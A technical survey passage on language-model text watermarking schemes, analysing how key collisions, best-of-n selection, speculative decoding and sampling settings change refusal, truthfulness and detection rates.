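Dathathri and colleagues found that tournament sampling and the Gumbel watermark both make responses to one prompt more alike, but that tournament sampling keeps more variety at the same detectability. Another way to keep variety is to have each key change the model's probabilities less. γ-reweight removes all probability from one half of the shuffled line, while the beta-watermark of Wu and colleagues (2024) leaves a share β there. Raising β from 0 to 0.3 cut the BLEU gap from 1.24 to 0.86, close to the 0.77 of ordinary sampling. But in a separate test on text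 generation, it also cut detection at a 1 percent false-positive rate from 94.7 to 40.7 percent.

### When a fixed key does no harm

A fixed key matters much less for the average over many different requests. Suppose N requests lead to responses that never share a window. Let each response have a reward, such as 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else, with standard deviation σ. For a randomly drawn key, every response has the original model's distribution. Because no two responses use the same random numbers, their rewards are also independent. The average reward therefore has the original expected value and a standard deviation of

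σ / √N

exactly as in ordinary sampling. If the model refuses each request with a probability of 90 percent, σ is 0.3. Over 10,000 requests, the refusal rate under one key then typically differs from 90 percent by about 0.3 percentage points, and over a million requests by about 0.03.

If an operator reruns the same 10,000 requests, however, a Gumbel key gives the same answers and the same average, whereas ordinary sampling would give new answers and a slightly different average. The small deviation from the model's expected average therefore remains until the operator changes the key.

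Collisions make the rewards depend on one another. If any two rewards have a correlation of ρ over keys, the standard deviation of the average becomes

σ √(1/N + ρ(1 − 1/N))

which never falls below σ√ρ, no matter how many requests the operator includes. Even a small correlation matters at the scale of a public chatbot. With ρ = 0.01 and σ = 0.3, the refusal rate under one key would typically be off by 3 percentage points, even over a billion requests.

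### When every reply starts from the same window

A chatbot's prompt usually ends with a few fixed tokens that mark the start of the model's turn. If these fill the watermark's context window, the first token of every reply under the same key depends on the same random numbers. As a hypothetical example, suppose that for each request in some group, the first token opens a refusal with probability 0.9 and an answer with probability 0.1. Under any one Gumbel key, either all of these replies open with a refusal or none do. Nine keys in ten produce refusals, so the refusal rate averaged over keys is still 90 percent, as the proof guarantees.

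Here ρ is 1, and adding more requests doesn't reduce the variation between keys. With one round of tournament sampling, ρ is only 0.045, and the refusal probability is 0.99, 0.81 or 0.9, depending on the key. Each further round changes a probability p to 1 − (1 − p)² for a quarter of keys and to p² for another quarter, and leaves it unchanged for the rest. After 30 rounds, almost every key puts the probability close to 0 or 1. The table shows the results for large numbers of requests, with half the vocabulary green for KGW.

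| Scheme | Refusal rate under individual keys | Average over keys | Standard deviation between keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 0 or 100% | 90% | 30 points |
| γ-reweight | 80 or 100% | 90% | 10 points |
| Tournament, 1 round | 81, 90 or 99% | 90% | 6.4 points |
| Tournament, 30 rounds | Mostly near 0 or 100% | 90% | 29 points |
| KGW, δ = 2 | 55, 90 or 98.5% | 83% | 17 points |

When keys and contexts repeat, refusal rates can vary more between keys under a distortion-free scheme than under a biased one. KGW, which is biased, lowers the average refusal rate, but an operator who draws an unlucky key is better off with KGW than with the distortion-free Gumbel watermark.

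Real requests do not all have the same refusal probability. With two possible openings, the Gumbel watermark refuses exactly when the refusal probability p exceeds a threshold

t = ln r₁ / (ln r₁ + ln r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the random numbers for refusing and answering. This threshold is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. An ordinary sampler in effect draws a new threshold for every request, while a fixed key with a shared first window applies the same one to all of them.

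That could even improve the model for most keys. Suppose it refuses dangerous requests with 98 percent probability and harmless ones with 2 percent probability. For 96 percent of keys, the threshold lies between these values, so the model refuses every dangerous request and answers every harmless one. For 2 percent of keys it answers everything, and for another 2 percent it refuses everything. Averaged over keys, the refusal rates are still 98 and 2 percent, but no operator would accept the worst keys.

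The real effect should be weaker than in this example, because a reply that opens with "I" can still become either a refusal or an answer, and a model can switch from one to the other later. A collision in the first few tokens is still bad, since Qi and colleagues found that safety training acts mainly there. Because the key is fixed, an operator can check for a large shift before release by running a safety benchmark with that key, and can draw a new key if the benchmark reveals one.

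### How existing systems seed the first tokens

The most widely available version of SynthID-Text is in transformers, a library for running open models. According to Desyatirikov's *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), its code starts every reply with an empty window and does not read the prompt. The first token therefore uses the same random numbers for every request, and the random numbers for the next few tokens depend only on how the reply has begun. Feng and colleagues cut their windows off at the start of the text, so their first token also uses the same random numbers every time.

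Other designs let the window reach back into the prompt, including the published algorithm for the beta-watermark and a version of SynthID-Text that Desyatirikov built for comparison. In a chat model, the last tokens of the prompt are usually the fixed markers, so a short window would again be the same for every request. Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid this by starting each response at a random place in their list. Christ, Gunn and Zamir avoid it by sampling the opening of each response without a watermark.

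Anthropic has published less about Claude's watermark. According to *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the key and "a few words that come before" determine each choice. The company compares this to a board game in which players replace dice rolls with successive digits of pi, starting from a randomly chosen digit. The comparison leaves out collisions. Games that start at different digits get unrelated rolls, but the watermark gives the same "roll" whenever the same preceding words recur under the same key.

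Anthropic does not disclose the window length, how it handles repeated windows or how often it changes keys, but Desyatirikov's experiments suggest that keys stay in use across requests. He asked Claude Fable 5.1 to complete phrases such as "I ate" with a 40-digit number and one of four fruits. He used nine numbers that differed only in their last digit. The share of Fable's most frequent fruit varied by an average of 57 percentage points between numbers, across the opening phrases. On two Claude models that had no watermark yet, it varied by 7 and 12 points.

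Anthropic later listed both models as watermarked. On one of them, Sonnet 5, the variation then rose from 12 to 47 points and nearly matched Fable's pattern, with a correlation of 0.86. Shared keys would explain this match. A fresh key for every request would have averaged the pattern away, although a small pool of keys would not.

The evidence is inconclusive. The other model, Haiku 4.5, still showed almost no variation, and a safety filter had blocked 44 percent of the requests to Fable. A small open model without a watermark varied by 59 points in the same test. The change in Sonnet 5 is more convincing because the comparison uses the same model name before and after marking. If the watermark caused the change, the test directly showed a key collision in a deployed system, where prompts with different openings led to the same preference because they ended in the same window.

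### Masking repeated windows

Dathathri and colleagues handle repetition with repeated-context masking, which turns the watermark off whenever a window has already been used and draws the token with ordinary randomness instead. Within a response, no two watermarked tokens share random numbers, so the single-token proof extends to the whole response.

An experiment by Desyatirikov shows the effect of masking. A small Qwen model, running SynthID-Text with a four-token window, had to choose a word after a repeated digit. A statistical test found the watermark's preference when the digit appeared four times. With five copies, the last four formed a window that had already occurred one token earlier, and the preference disappeared.

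How much masking protects depends on a setting K, the number of responses in the system's history. With K = 1, the system clears all windows from its history when a response ends, so the guarantee covers one response at a time. With a larger K, the guarantee covers K responses jointly, including whether they repeat one another. With an unlimited history, it covers all responses jointly.

Dathathri and colleagues mostly used K = 1, and the configuration they put into Gemini has the guarantee for a single response. They acknowledge that it makes repeated responses more alike. It also does nothing about a first window shared between replies, because every reply starts with an empty history. If the system kept a history across K responses instead, it would watermark the first token from that window in at most one reply in K and sample it normally in the others.

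A long history has two drawbacks, though. All servers that run the model must share it and check it for every token, and the watermark becomes harder to detect. A popular service would soon use up the most common windows, leaving a watermark only in rarer phrases. The detector can identify a window that repeats within a text, but it has no record of which ones other responses have used up, so it counts unmarked tokens as if they carried a signal. If half the tokens in a text are unmarked for this reason, the average signal per token is halved and the detector needs about four times as much text.

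Losing the signal in common phrases is mostly good for alignment, since stock refusals would return to ordinary sampling. Desyatirikov's version of SynthID-Text gains some of this benefit without storing other users' responses. It adds the windows in the prompt to the history, which keeps the model from watermarking text that it copies from the user. In a conversation with several turns, the markers before the current reply also appeared before earlier replies, so the first token of the current reply is not watermarked as long as the history still contains that window.

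### Rotation, longer windows and nonces

An operator could also reduce collisions by picking one of M keys at random for each response. The refusal rate would then be the average of the rates under those M keys, and its standard deviation across sets of keys would shrink by a factor of √M. The 30-point standard deviation in the Gumbel example would fall to 3 points with 100 keys and 0.3 points with 10,000. If each key fixes the response to a prompt, the same prompt can also produce up to M different responses.

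Changing the key once a month would have neither effect, because only one key is in use at any time. A user who regenerates an answer would still get the same text, and the refusal rate could jump with each change. Safety tests under the old key would also be less informative about the new one.

Longer windows repeat less often, but they make the watermark easier to remove. Editing one token changes the score of that token and the random numbers for the next h tokens, where h is the window length. If an editor replaces a random 10 percent of tokens, a token and its window remain intact with probability 0.9^(h+1). That is 59 percent for h = 4 and 11 percent for h = 20. To compensate, the detector would need about 3 times as much text for h = 4 and 84 times as much for h = 20. According to Feng and colleagues, existing schemes typically use windows of one to three tokens.

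A longer window helps at the start of a reply only if it reaches past the markers into the user's request. The detector normally sees only the reply, so it could not recompute the numbers for the first h tokens, and those tokens would add no evidence. Sampling them without a watermark would therefore not weaken detection, and it would completely remove the key's influence on them.

A nonce, a random number generated for a single use, would separate responses more thoroughly. If the sampler hashed a new nonce along with the key and the window, even identical prompts would get unrelated random numbers. But the detector would need to know which nonce was used, and plain text has no hidden place to store it. Trying every possible nonce takes as much computation as trying that many keys. A 20-bit nonce already has about a million values, and among a million responses to the same prompt, many would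 still share one.

Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme uses a random starting place in its list as a nonce, and Christ, Gunn and Zamir's scheme uses the opening of the response. The detector can find either nonce by searching.

### Limiting the change under every key

All of these remedies try to keep random numbers from repeating. Han and Hashimoto (2026), in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, instead limit what any single key can do. Their watermark, designed to protect users' privacy, satisfies

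e^(−ε) P(y) ≤ Pₖ(y) ≤ e^ε P(y)

for every response y and every key k. To generate a response, the sampler draws a complete candidate from the model and uses a keyed hash to label it green or red. It returns a green candidate at once. It returns a red one with probability e^(−ε) and otherwise draws again, up to a set number of attempts. With ε = 1, this took about 1.5 candidates per response on average.

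Summing the inequality over all harmful responses shows that no key can raise or lower their total probability by more than a factor of e^ε. With ε = 1, a harmful answer that the original model gives 10 percent of the time could rise to at most about 27 percent under the worst key. With ε = 0.1, the limit is about 11 percent. Because the limit is a ratio, it is also useful for rare events, unlike the bound for undetectable watermarks. An answer with a probability of one in a billion stays below three in a billion when ε = 1.

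The same inequality applies to the responses a detector flags. With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 1 percent on the original model's text, the detector can catch at most 2.7 percent of watermarked responses. Han and Hashimoto therefore use the watermark to estimate what share of a large collection came from the model, with a typical error of about 4 percentage points on web text. A provider that has to identify individual passages needs a much larger ε, which makes the limit on harmful answers too loose to offer much protection.

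## What happens when one of several responses is selected

A system can generate several responses to a prompt and show the user only one. It may pick the response that a reward model prefers, the most fluent one, or the one with the strongest watermark. Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up language models, makes similar choices for individual tokens. A proof that covers a single response does not necessarily cover the selected one, because selection also depends on how the candidates relate to one another.

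### Alignment Resampling

Verma and colleagues propose Alignment Resampling to repair the alignment losses they measured under watermarking. The method is best-of-n sampling with a watermark. The watermarked model generates n responses to the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one.

With four candidates, all four main models were at least as truthful as they were with a single unwatermarked response. Unsafe answers and needless refusals generally fell too. The results were similar with a second reward model, except that Phi-3-Mini under KGW refused slightly more harmless requests. Using two candidates doubles the work of generation, but a server can produce them in parallel and process the prompt only once, so the user waits much less than twice as long.

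### Why the Gumbel watermark gains nothing

Selection works only if the candidates differ. KGW produces different candidates because it still draws each token with ordinary randomness. With the standard Gumbel watermark, the key collisions that Wu and colleagues describe make all n candidates identical, so selecting one with a reward model has no effect.

Suppose the first token decides whether a reply refuses a dangerous request (90 percent) or answers it (10 percent), and a perfect reward model, which always prefers a refusal, chooses between two candidate replies. The final reply is harmful only if both candidates are. The table gives the chance of a harmful reply, averaged over keys, when both candidates use the same random numbers for the first token. For KGW, half the vocabulary is green.

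| Sampler | One response | Better of two |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 10% | 1% |
| Gumbel | 10% | 10% |
| Tournament, 1 round | 10% | 1.4% |
| Tournament, 30 rounds | 10% | about 9% |
| KGW, δ = 2 | 16.6% | 5.6% |
| Gumbel, a separate key for each candidate | 10% | 1% |

The Gumbel watermark and the tournament are distortion-free for a single response, but they lose some or all of the benefit of selecting one of n responses. Selection requires a many-response guarantee that covers at least n responses. The selected response then has exactly the same distribution as one selected in the same way without a watermark. An undetectable watermark gives the same guarantee up to a negligible difference.

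There is a direct conflict between a strong watermark and varied candidates. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Trade-off Between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency*, define the strength of an unbiased watermark at one token as

strength = entropy of P − average entropy of Pₖ

where P is the model's distribution for the token and Pₖ is the distribution under key k. The second term is the randomness that remains once the key is fixed, and it is all that candidates with the same key and context can use to differ. Strength reaches its maximum when that term is zero, as it is for the Gumbel watermark and for a tournament with unlimited rounds.

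### A second random draw

Verma and colleagues restore variety by changing the last step of the Gumbel watermark. The standard watermark takes the token with the highest sum of log-probability and keyed noise. Verma and colleagues apply softmax to these sums and draw a token with ordinary randomness. *GumbelSoft* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed this sampler with an adjustable softmax temperature τ. Setting τ = 1 gives the version of Verma and colleagues, and the sampler approaches the standard watermark as τ approaches zero.

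The second draw breaks distortion-freeness. To see by how much, take two tokens with probabilities p and 1 − p. The exponential of Gumbel noise is 1/E, where E is an exponential waiting time with mean 1. For a given key, the first token's new probability is therefore

q = (p/E₁) / (p/E₁ + (1 − p)/E₂)

Let V = E₂/(E₁ + E₂). For two independent waiting times with the same mean, this share is uniform between 0 and 1, and q becomes

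q = pV / (pV + (1 − p)(1 − V))

Averaging over V gives, for any p other than one half,

p/(2p − 1) − [p(1 − p)/(2p − 1)²] × ln(p/(1 − p))

For p = 0.9 this is 1.125 − 0.309, or 0.816. For p = 0.99 it is about 0.963, so the alternative's probability rises from 1 percent to nearly 4 percent. At p = 0.5 the probabilities don't change, by symmetry.

| Rare token, original model | With the second draw | KGW, δ = 2 |
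|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.4% | 16.6% |
| 1% | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.59% | 0.24% |

In these cases the repaired Gumbel watermark is more biased than KGW, the biased scheme it is usually contrasted with. The difference is larger for rare tokens. With two tokens, KGW at this setting never multiplies a rare token's average probability by more than about 2.4. The second draw multiplies a small probability s by roughly ln(1/s) − 1, which is almost 13 for an event with a probability of one in a million. This ratio has no upper limit as tokens get rarer. Verma and colleagues describe the distortion as bounded because the ratio is finite for every token.

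This happens because the sampler adds noise twice. Drawing from a softmax is the same as adding fresh Gumbel noise and picking the token with the largest sum, so every log-probability receives keyed noise and then fresh noise. In the two examples above, this has about the same effect as raising the temperature from 1 to between 1.4 and 1.5. A smaller τ shrinks the fresh noise. At τ = 0.3, a setting that Fu and colleagues favour, a token with a 90 percent probability keeps about 89 percent.

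The candidates also remain correlated because they share the keyed noise. In the refusal example, the second draw makes a single response harmful 18.4 percent of the time. At that rate, two independent candidates would both be harmful 3.4 percent of the time, but two candidates under one key are both harmful 7.9 percent of the time. That is still below the 10 percent rate for a single unwatermarked response, but selecting between two unwatermarked responses would lower the rate to 1 percent. Real candidates can also diverge at later tokens, so the correlation should usually matter less than it does here.

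### Variety without the distortion

Fu and colleagues compared three ways of varying the Gumbel watermark's output. They had Llama-2-7B-chat answer 20 prompts 50 times each and measured the overlap between answers to the same prompt with Self-BLEU, which is 1 when all the answers are identical. They measured detection separately, on 100 tokens. These settings give similar variety:

| Method | Self-BLEU | Detection (AUROC) |
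|---|---|---|
| Standard watermark | 1.000 | 0.908 |
| Skip the watermark for 20% of tokens | 0.762 | 0.867 |
| Shift the keyed numbers by up to 100 places | 0.751 | 0.670 |
| Second draw, τ = 0.3 | 0.745 | 0.911 |

The second draw is the only one of the three methods that changes the average token probabilities, although it looks best here. Randomly skipping the watermark means that some tokens are drawn with keyed numbers and others with ordinary ones, but both kinds follow the model's distribution. Shifting the list also leaves the numbers uniform. Both of these methods make the watermark harder to detect.

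A newer method avoids most of that cost. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal2*, blend each keyed number R with fresh noise before the Gumbel race begins:

R′ = Φ(ρ Φ⁻¹(R) + √(1 − ρ²) η)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, η is fresh noise drawn from that distribution, and ρ sets the strength. The inverse of Φ turns the uniform number R into a standard normal one. The weights ρ and √(1 − ρ²) keep the variance at 1, so the sum is also standard normal, and Φ turns it back into a uniform number. The race therefore still gives every token its original probability. This method, called a Gaussian copula, comes from an earlier scheme, AutoMark.

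With ρ = 1 this is the standard Gumbel watermark, and with ρ = 0 there is no watermark. A value of about 0.81 uses half of a typical token's entropy and leaves the other half for variety. At equal variety and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, TextSeal2's detection rate on 100-token answers was 8 to 22 percentage points higher than that of Meta's earlier TextSeal, which picks one of two keys at random for each token. An operator therefore no longer has to accept a biased sampler to combine Alignment Resampling with a Gumbel watermark. The candidates are still not independent, however, because they share the keyed part of the noise.

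Giving each of the n candidates its own key also solves that problem. The candidates are then independent on average over keys, and the comparison with unwatermarked best-of-n is exact. The detector must test n keys, which is a small burden for two or four candidates.

### How much selection can gain

Verma and colleagues also give a theoretical estimate of how many candidates are needed. Let r be the reward, and let σ be its standard deviation. Their theorem states that

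average r of the selected watermarked response − average r of one unwatermarked response ≥ C √(ln n) − ε

where ε is the average reward lost to watermarking and C = σ/√(π ln 2). The proof splits the left side into two parts. One is the gain from picking the best of n watermarked responses instead of a single one, and the other is the loss from watermarking a single response. The first part is the expected maximum of n random rewards minus their mean, for which statisticians have standard bounds.

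The theorem subtracts ε as a loss, so ε should be the unwatermarked average minus the watermarked one. The appendix defines ε the other way round, which makes it negative when the watermark does harm, but still subtracts it. Suppose the watermark lowers the average by 0.3σ. With the correct sign, the better of two watermarked candidates averages at least 0.26σ above a single unwatermarked response. With the appendix's definition, the loss would be added instead of subtracted, and the bound would wrongly be 0.86σ.

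The constant C makes the bound equal to σ√(log₂ n / π). Giboulot and Furon (2024), in *WaterMax*, tabulate the exact expected maximum of n independent normal variables for a different purpose, and their values show how loose the bound becomes:

| Candidates | Bound on the gain | Exact gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0.56σ |
| 4 | 0.80σ | 1.03σ |
| 8 | 0.98σ | 1.42σ |
| 10 | 1.03σ | 1.54σ |

The bound is exact for two candidates. When the number of candidates, n, is very large, the exact gain approaches σ√(2 ln n), about twice the bound, so the bound is not tight, contrary to a corollary in the paper.

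Verma and colleagues nevertheless report that measured rewards followed the bound closely at temperatures from 0.8 to 1.0. If σ is the right spread, real selection gained less than the theory predicts for independent normal rewards. One possible reason is that σ includes differences between easy and hard prompts, while selection can exploit only the spread among responses to the same prompt.

Independence matters just as much. If the rewards of any two candidates have a correlation of c, the part they share cancels out of the comparison and the gain shrinks to

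(exact gain for independent candidates) × √(1 − c)

With c = 0.3, two candidates gain 0.47σ instead of 0.56σ. With c = 1, as under the standard Gumbel watermark, they gain nothing.

The normal distribution describes safety poorly, because a response is often simply harmful or not. If each of n independent candidates is harmful with probability h, selection with a perfect reward model returns a harmful one with probability hⁿ. Two candidates reduce a 10 percent risk to 1 percent, but a jailbreak that succeeds 99 percent of the time still succeeds about 98 percent of the time. An average gain in reward can therefore consist mostly of improvements on requests the model already handled fairly well. The gain is also measured by the reward model's score, so if that model scores confident falsehoods above true answers, selection will make falsehoods more common.

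### Compensation is not neutrality

The theorem compares n watermarked responses with one unwatermarked response. An operator without a watermark can also generate n responses and pick the best, and Verma and colleagues assume the same σ for both models. Both then gain the same amount. With a loss of 0.3σ and the exact gains, the average rewards relative to a single unwatermarked response are:

| Candidates | Without a watermark | With a watermark | Difference |
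|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.30σ | 0.30σ |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0.26σ | 0.30σ |
| 4 | 1.03σ | 0.73σ | 0.30σ |

The watermark reduces alignment as much after selection as before it. If the watermarked system beats the single-response baseline, the operator has used extra computation to compensate for that loss. This may be sensible in practice, but it does not show that the watermark is neutral. A test of neutrality would apply the same reward model to the same number of candidates in both the watermarked and unwatermarked systems.

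The difference could shrink if the watermark made responses more varied, because the gain increases with σ. The second random draw might make them more varied, since it acts like a higher temperature. But Verma and colleagues saw no significant difference in the spread of rewards.

### Detection after selection

Every candidate carries the watermark, so a selected response should be about as detectable as any other. Verma and colleagues checked this with 1,024 prompts and two candidates. The table gives the share of watermarked responses that the detector missed.

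| Model | Watermark | False positives | Missed, one response | Missed, better of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | KGW | 5.9% | 6.5% | 6.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gumbel | 5.9% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini | KGW | 10.1% | 10.4% | 8.9% |
| Phi-3-Mini | Gumbel | 8.1% | 3.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | KGW | 6.3% | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Gumbel | 4.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The changes go in both directions and are no larger than chance would produce with about a thousand responses. But the false-positive rates are far too high for a public detector, and a stricter threshold might reveal a difference that does not appear at these settings. Selection can also affect detection indirectly by changing the length of responses. The watermark is easier to detect if the reward model favours long answers and harder to detect if it favours short refusals.

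### Choosing the most fluent response

A reward model is an extra component, so Verma and colleagues also tried selecting the candidate with the lowest perplexity. On Llama 3.1 8B, this recovered none of the reward lost under KGW and little of the reward lost under the Gumbel watermark, and generating more candidates did not help. With this selection method and the Gumbel watermark, three of their models produced more unsafe responses than they did without a watermark.

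Selecting for low perplexity makes common responses more common. In the refusal example, choosing the more probable of two independent first tokens raises the refusal rate from 90 to 99 percent. But if a jailbreak has already made compliance 90 percent likely, the same rule raises compliance to 99 percent. Selection has this effect even without a watermark, so no watermarking proof can show that the selected response follows the original model's distribution. A guarantee for n responses shows only that the watermark doesn't change the effect of selecting among them.

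Verma and colleagues attribute this selection rule to WaterMax. In the WaterMax paper, Giboulot and Furon instead select the text with the lowest p-value from the watermark detector, meaning the one that looks most strongly watermarked. They use perplexity only afterwards, to check its quality.

### Choosing the strongest watermark

WaterMax creates its watermark entirely by selection. The model writes n drafts with ordinary randomness. A keyed hash gives every token in a draft a score, the detector converts the total into a p-value, and the system outputs the draft with the lowest one. An unwatermarked text has a p-value below a threshold α with probability α, so at least one of n independent drafts does with probability

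1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

This does not depend on the length of the text. But at α = one in a million, detecting 96 percent of texts would take more than three million drafts of each. WaterMax therefore generates text in chunks. It writes several drafts of the first chunk, keeps the best one and continues from there. With nine chunks of about 57 tokens and 15 drafts of each chunk, it reaches the same detection rate with the computation needed to generate 15 complete texts.

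WaterMax is exactly distortion-free with two drafts per chunk, provided the drafts are independent and the keyed scores are fresh. The reason is the same as for a SynthID tournament with two candidates per match.

With more than two drafts, duplicates are at a disadvantage, as they are in a tournament. Giboulot and Furon show that this effect vanishes when every possible chunk is improbable, and they write that highly probable chunks never occur in practice. That is reasonable for the news articles, book reports and stories in their tests, but not for stock refusals, which can contain highly probable chunks.

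Suppose a model gives one fixed refusal 60 percent of the time, varied refusals 30 percent of the time and varied harmful answers 10 percent of the time, and each response fits in one chunk. With ten drafts, the fixed refusal usually appears about six times, but the selection counts it only once. The paper's formula for this case gives it a 22.6 percent probability of being selected, averaged over keys. The other responses share the rest in their original three-to-one ratio, so the probability of a harmful answer rises from 10 to about 19 percent.

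To get more varied drafts, Giboulot and Furon recommend choosing the first few tokens of each by beam search, which returns n different openings for n drafts. No chunk can then appear twice, and since each draft is equally likely to be selected, no chunk can have a probability above 1/n. With ten drafts, a refusal that the model would have given in the same exact wording 90 percent of the time could appear at most 10 percent of the time. Other refusals might replace it, but the method doesn't ensure this.

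A different selection rule removes the bias. The system can run the Gumbel race between the distinct drafts and give a draft that occurs c times among n the probability c/n. Averaged over keys, that draft wins with probability c/n, and the average of c/n over random sets of n drafts is the model's original probability for that draft. *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (2024) proves that a scheme that works on complete samples can stay distortion-free when it generates text in successive chunks and applies several keys in turn. The proof is by induction and assumes that the random numbers from different keys are independent.

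An operator might also regenerate any response in which the detector misses the watermark. This too selects by the watermark, and it can be much worse than WaterMax. For example, a model might refuse 90 percent of the time in one short sentence and otherwise give a long harmful answer. If the detector finds the watermark in 10 percent of the refusals and 90 percent of the harmful answers, and the system retries until the watermark is found, half of the final responses are harmful. Selecting by p-value avoids this particular problem because p-values adjust for length.

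### Speculative decoding

Large models are slow partly because they generate one token at a time. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large target model checks them all at once. The system accepts a proposed token x with probability min(1, P(x)/Q(x)), where P(x) and Q(x) are the target and draft models' probabilities for x. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens for which P is greater than Q, with probability proportional to P − Q.

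Suppose the target model refuses with probability 0.9 and answers with probability 0.1, while the less cautious draft model refuses with probability 0.7 and answers with probability 0.3. The system accepts every proposed refusal, accepts each proposed answer with probability 1/3, and replaces rejected answers with refusals. It therefore answers with probability 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1 and refuses with probability 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9, exactly matching the target model. It accepts 80 percent of proposals overall.

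The proof requires the acceptance decision to be independent of the draw that produced the proposal. Suppose a watermark uses the interval method and proposes an answer when its number u is above 0.7. If a programming shortcut reused the same u and the system accepted the answer when u was below 1/3, it would never accept one, and the 10 percent chance of an answer would fall to zero. If it accepted when 1 − u was below 1/3, it would accept every answer, and the chance would rise to the draft model's 30 percent, so the weaker model would determine how often the system refuses.

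Even with independent numbers, watermarking conflicts with speed. Zhengmian Hu and Heng Huang proved in 2024 that no method can always preserve both the full watermark and the highest acceptance rate. He and colleagues explain that "preserved" here means every token has exactly the distribution the watermark would give it under that key. A system can decide acceptance using the original probabilities, which keeps the speed but weakens the signal, or it can compare the watermarked versions of the two models, which keeps the signal but rejects more proposals. Both approaches can be unbiased, so the trade-off need not reduce alignment.

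He and colleagues avoid the trade-off by measuring strength with their entropy formula instead. They make the acceptance decision pseudorandom too, so the key determines every step. According to their theorem, the output is unbiased, the acceptance rate is as high as without a watermark, and the strength is at its maximum. The theorem requires three independent sets of keyed numbers, for the draft, the acceptance decision and the replacement. In tests with pairs of Llama and Gemma models, the acceptance rate matched ordinary speculative decoding and detection improved. But maximum strength again means that a fixed key and context always give the same token, so this method would leave Alignment Resampling without distinct candidates.

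*Watermarkable Multi-Draft Speculative Sampling via Poisson Processes* (2026) extends unbiased watermarking to several proposals per position, which speeds up generation further without weakening the watermark. TextSeal2 combines speculative decoding with variety. Sander and colleagues treat each draft token as the winner of a race. When the race ends, the losers' remaining waiting times are still exponential and independent of the result, because the time left in an exponential wait doesn't depend on how long it has already run. The system uses these remaining times to run a second race, which determines where to stop accepting draft tokens and which token to output there.

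In tests with Qwen3.5-9B, TextSeal2 kept the normal rate of 2.74 tokens per round and detected 89 percent of 200-token answers. The earlier TextSeal detected 71 percent when its answers were equally varied. The recipe for textGrain, OpenAI's watermark, compares watermarked distributions and produced 5 percent fewer tokens per round.

The proof that the text follows the target model requires fresh keyed numbers in every round, so even the numbers used for rejected drafts cannot be reused. Those numbers affected whether the system rejected the draft, and reusing them would carry that information into later tokens. Once TextSeal2 reads a context window, it therefore counts that window as used, even if the draft never reaches the user. The proof also fails if the second race reuses the original waiting times instead of the leftover ones, and Sander and colleagues measured the resulting distortion.

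### Temperature and top-p

Operators also restrict a model's choices before it draws a token. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches p and discards the rest. The single-token guarantee defined by Kuditipudi and colleagues still holds under such settings if the watermark is applied after them, as it is in SynthID-Text and TextSeal2.

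Running the tournament before applying top-p or temperature can change how often the model refuses, even when averaged over keys. Suppose the model refuses with probability 0.9, and top-p is set to 0.85. Without a watermark, top-p keeps only the refusal. If the system ran one tournament round first, the refusal's probability would become 0.99, 0.81 or 0.9, depending on the key. At 0.81, which is below the threshold, top-p would keep the answer as well. Averaged over keys, the model would answer almost 5 percent of the time instead of never. With a temperature of 0.5 instead of top-p, the average chance of an answer would be 1.9 percent if the temperature were applied after the tournament, and 1.2 percent if it were applied before.

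The single-token theorem allows the settings to change during a response, as long as they do not depend on the keyed numbers for the next token. For example, a system could lower the temperature whenever a user asks for facts. If it instead raised the temperature whenever the watermark so far looked weak, the theorem would still hold at every step. Each token's keyed numbers would be fresh, so on average the token would follow the distribution set by the current temperature. But the complete response would have a different distribution from the original model's, because the original model has no watermark to monitor and would never have made that change.

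## Measured effects on truthfulness, refusals and jailbreaks

In a 2026 study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Verma and colleagues tested KGW and the Gumbel watermark on four open models: Phi-3-Mini, Mistral 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. All four became less truthful under both watermarks. Phi-3-Mini also refused far more harmless requests, while Qwen2 refused fewer of them and gave more unsafe answers. In both Phi-3-Mini and Qwen2, the changes were larger under the Gumbel watermark, which in its standard form provably leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged on average over keys.

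### How the experiments worked

Verma and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities as they are, so that any change would come from the watermark. Deployed systems often use temperatures of 0.7 or 0.8.

They measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that tempt a model to repeat popular misconceptions. GPT-4o-Mini, a small OpenAI model, judged the answers. For needless refusals they used 680 harmless requests that look dangerous, 500 from a collection called OR-Bench and 180 from another called XSTest. The 3,819 safety prompts came from five collections:

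| Collection | Prompts |
|---|---|
| SAP200 | 1,600 |
| BeaverTails | 699 |
| AdvBench | 520 |
| ALERT | 500 |
| ALERT Adversarial | 500 |

GPT-4o-Mini also judged safety. It was instructed to label each response "safe" or "unsafe" and to list which of 14 harm categories each unsafe response fell into. A response can fall into several categories, so the category totals overlap. In an example given to the judge, a single answer about spreading malware falls into three categories.

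For KGW, the paper gives the settings δ = 2 and γ = 0.25 only for its published example responses. It omits error bars, the number of keys used in the experiments and the size of the context window in tokens, and these omissions matter a good deal for the Gumbel results.

### Truthfulness and reward

Truthfulness fell in all four models under both watermarks, and more under KGW than under the Gumbel watermark. The losses appeared both on questions with only one correct answer, where a watermark has little room to change the wording, and on questions that a model can answer truthfully in many ways.

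Verma and colleagues also used a reward model, ArmoRM, to score responses to 1,024 prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average reward under KGW fell steadily as they raised the bias δ, while the average without a watermark stayed the same. This is what one would expect if the bias itself lowers the reward.

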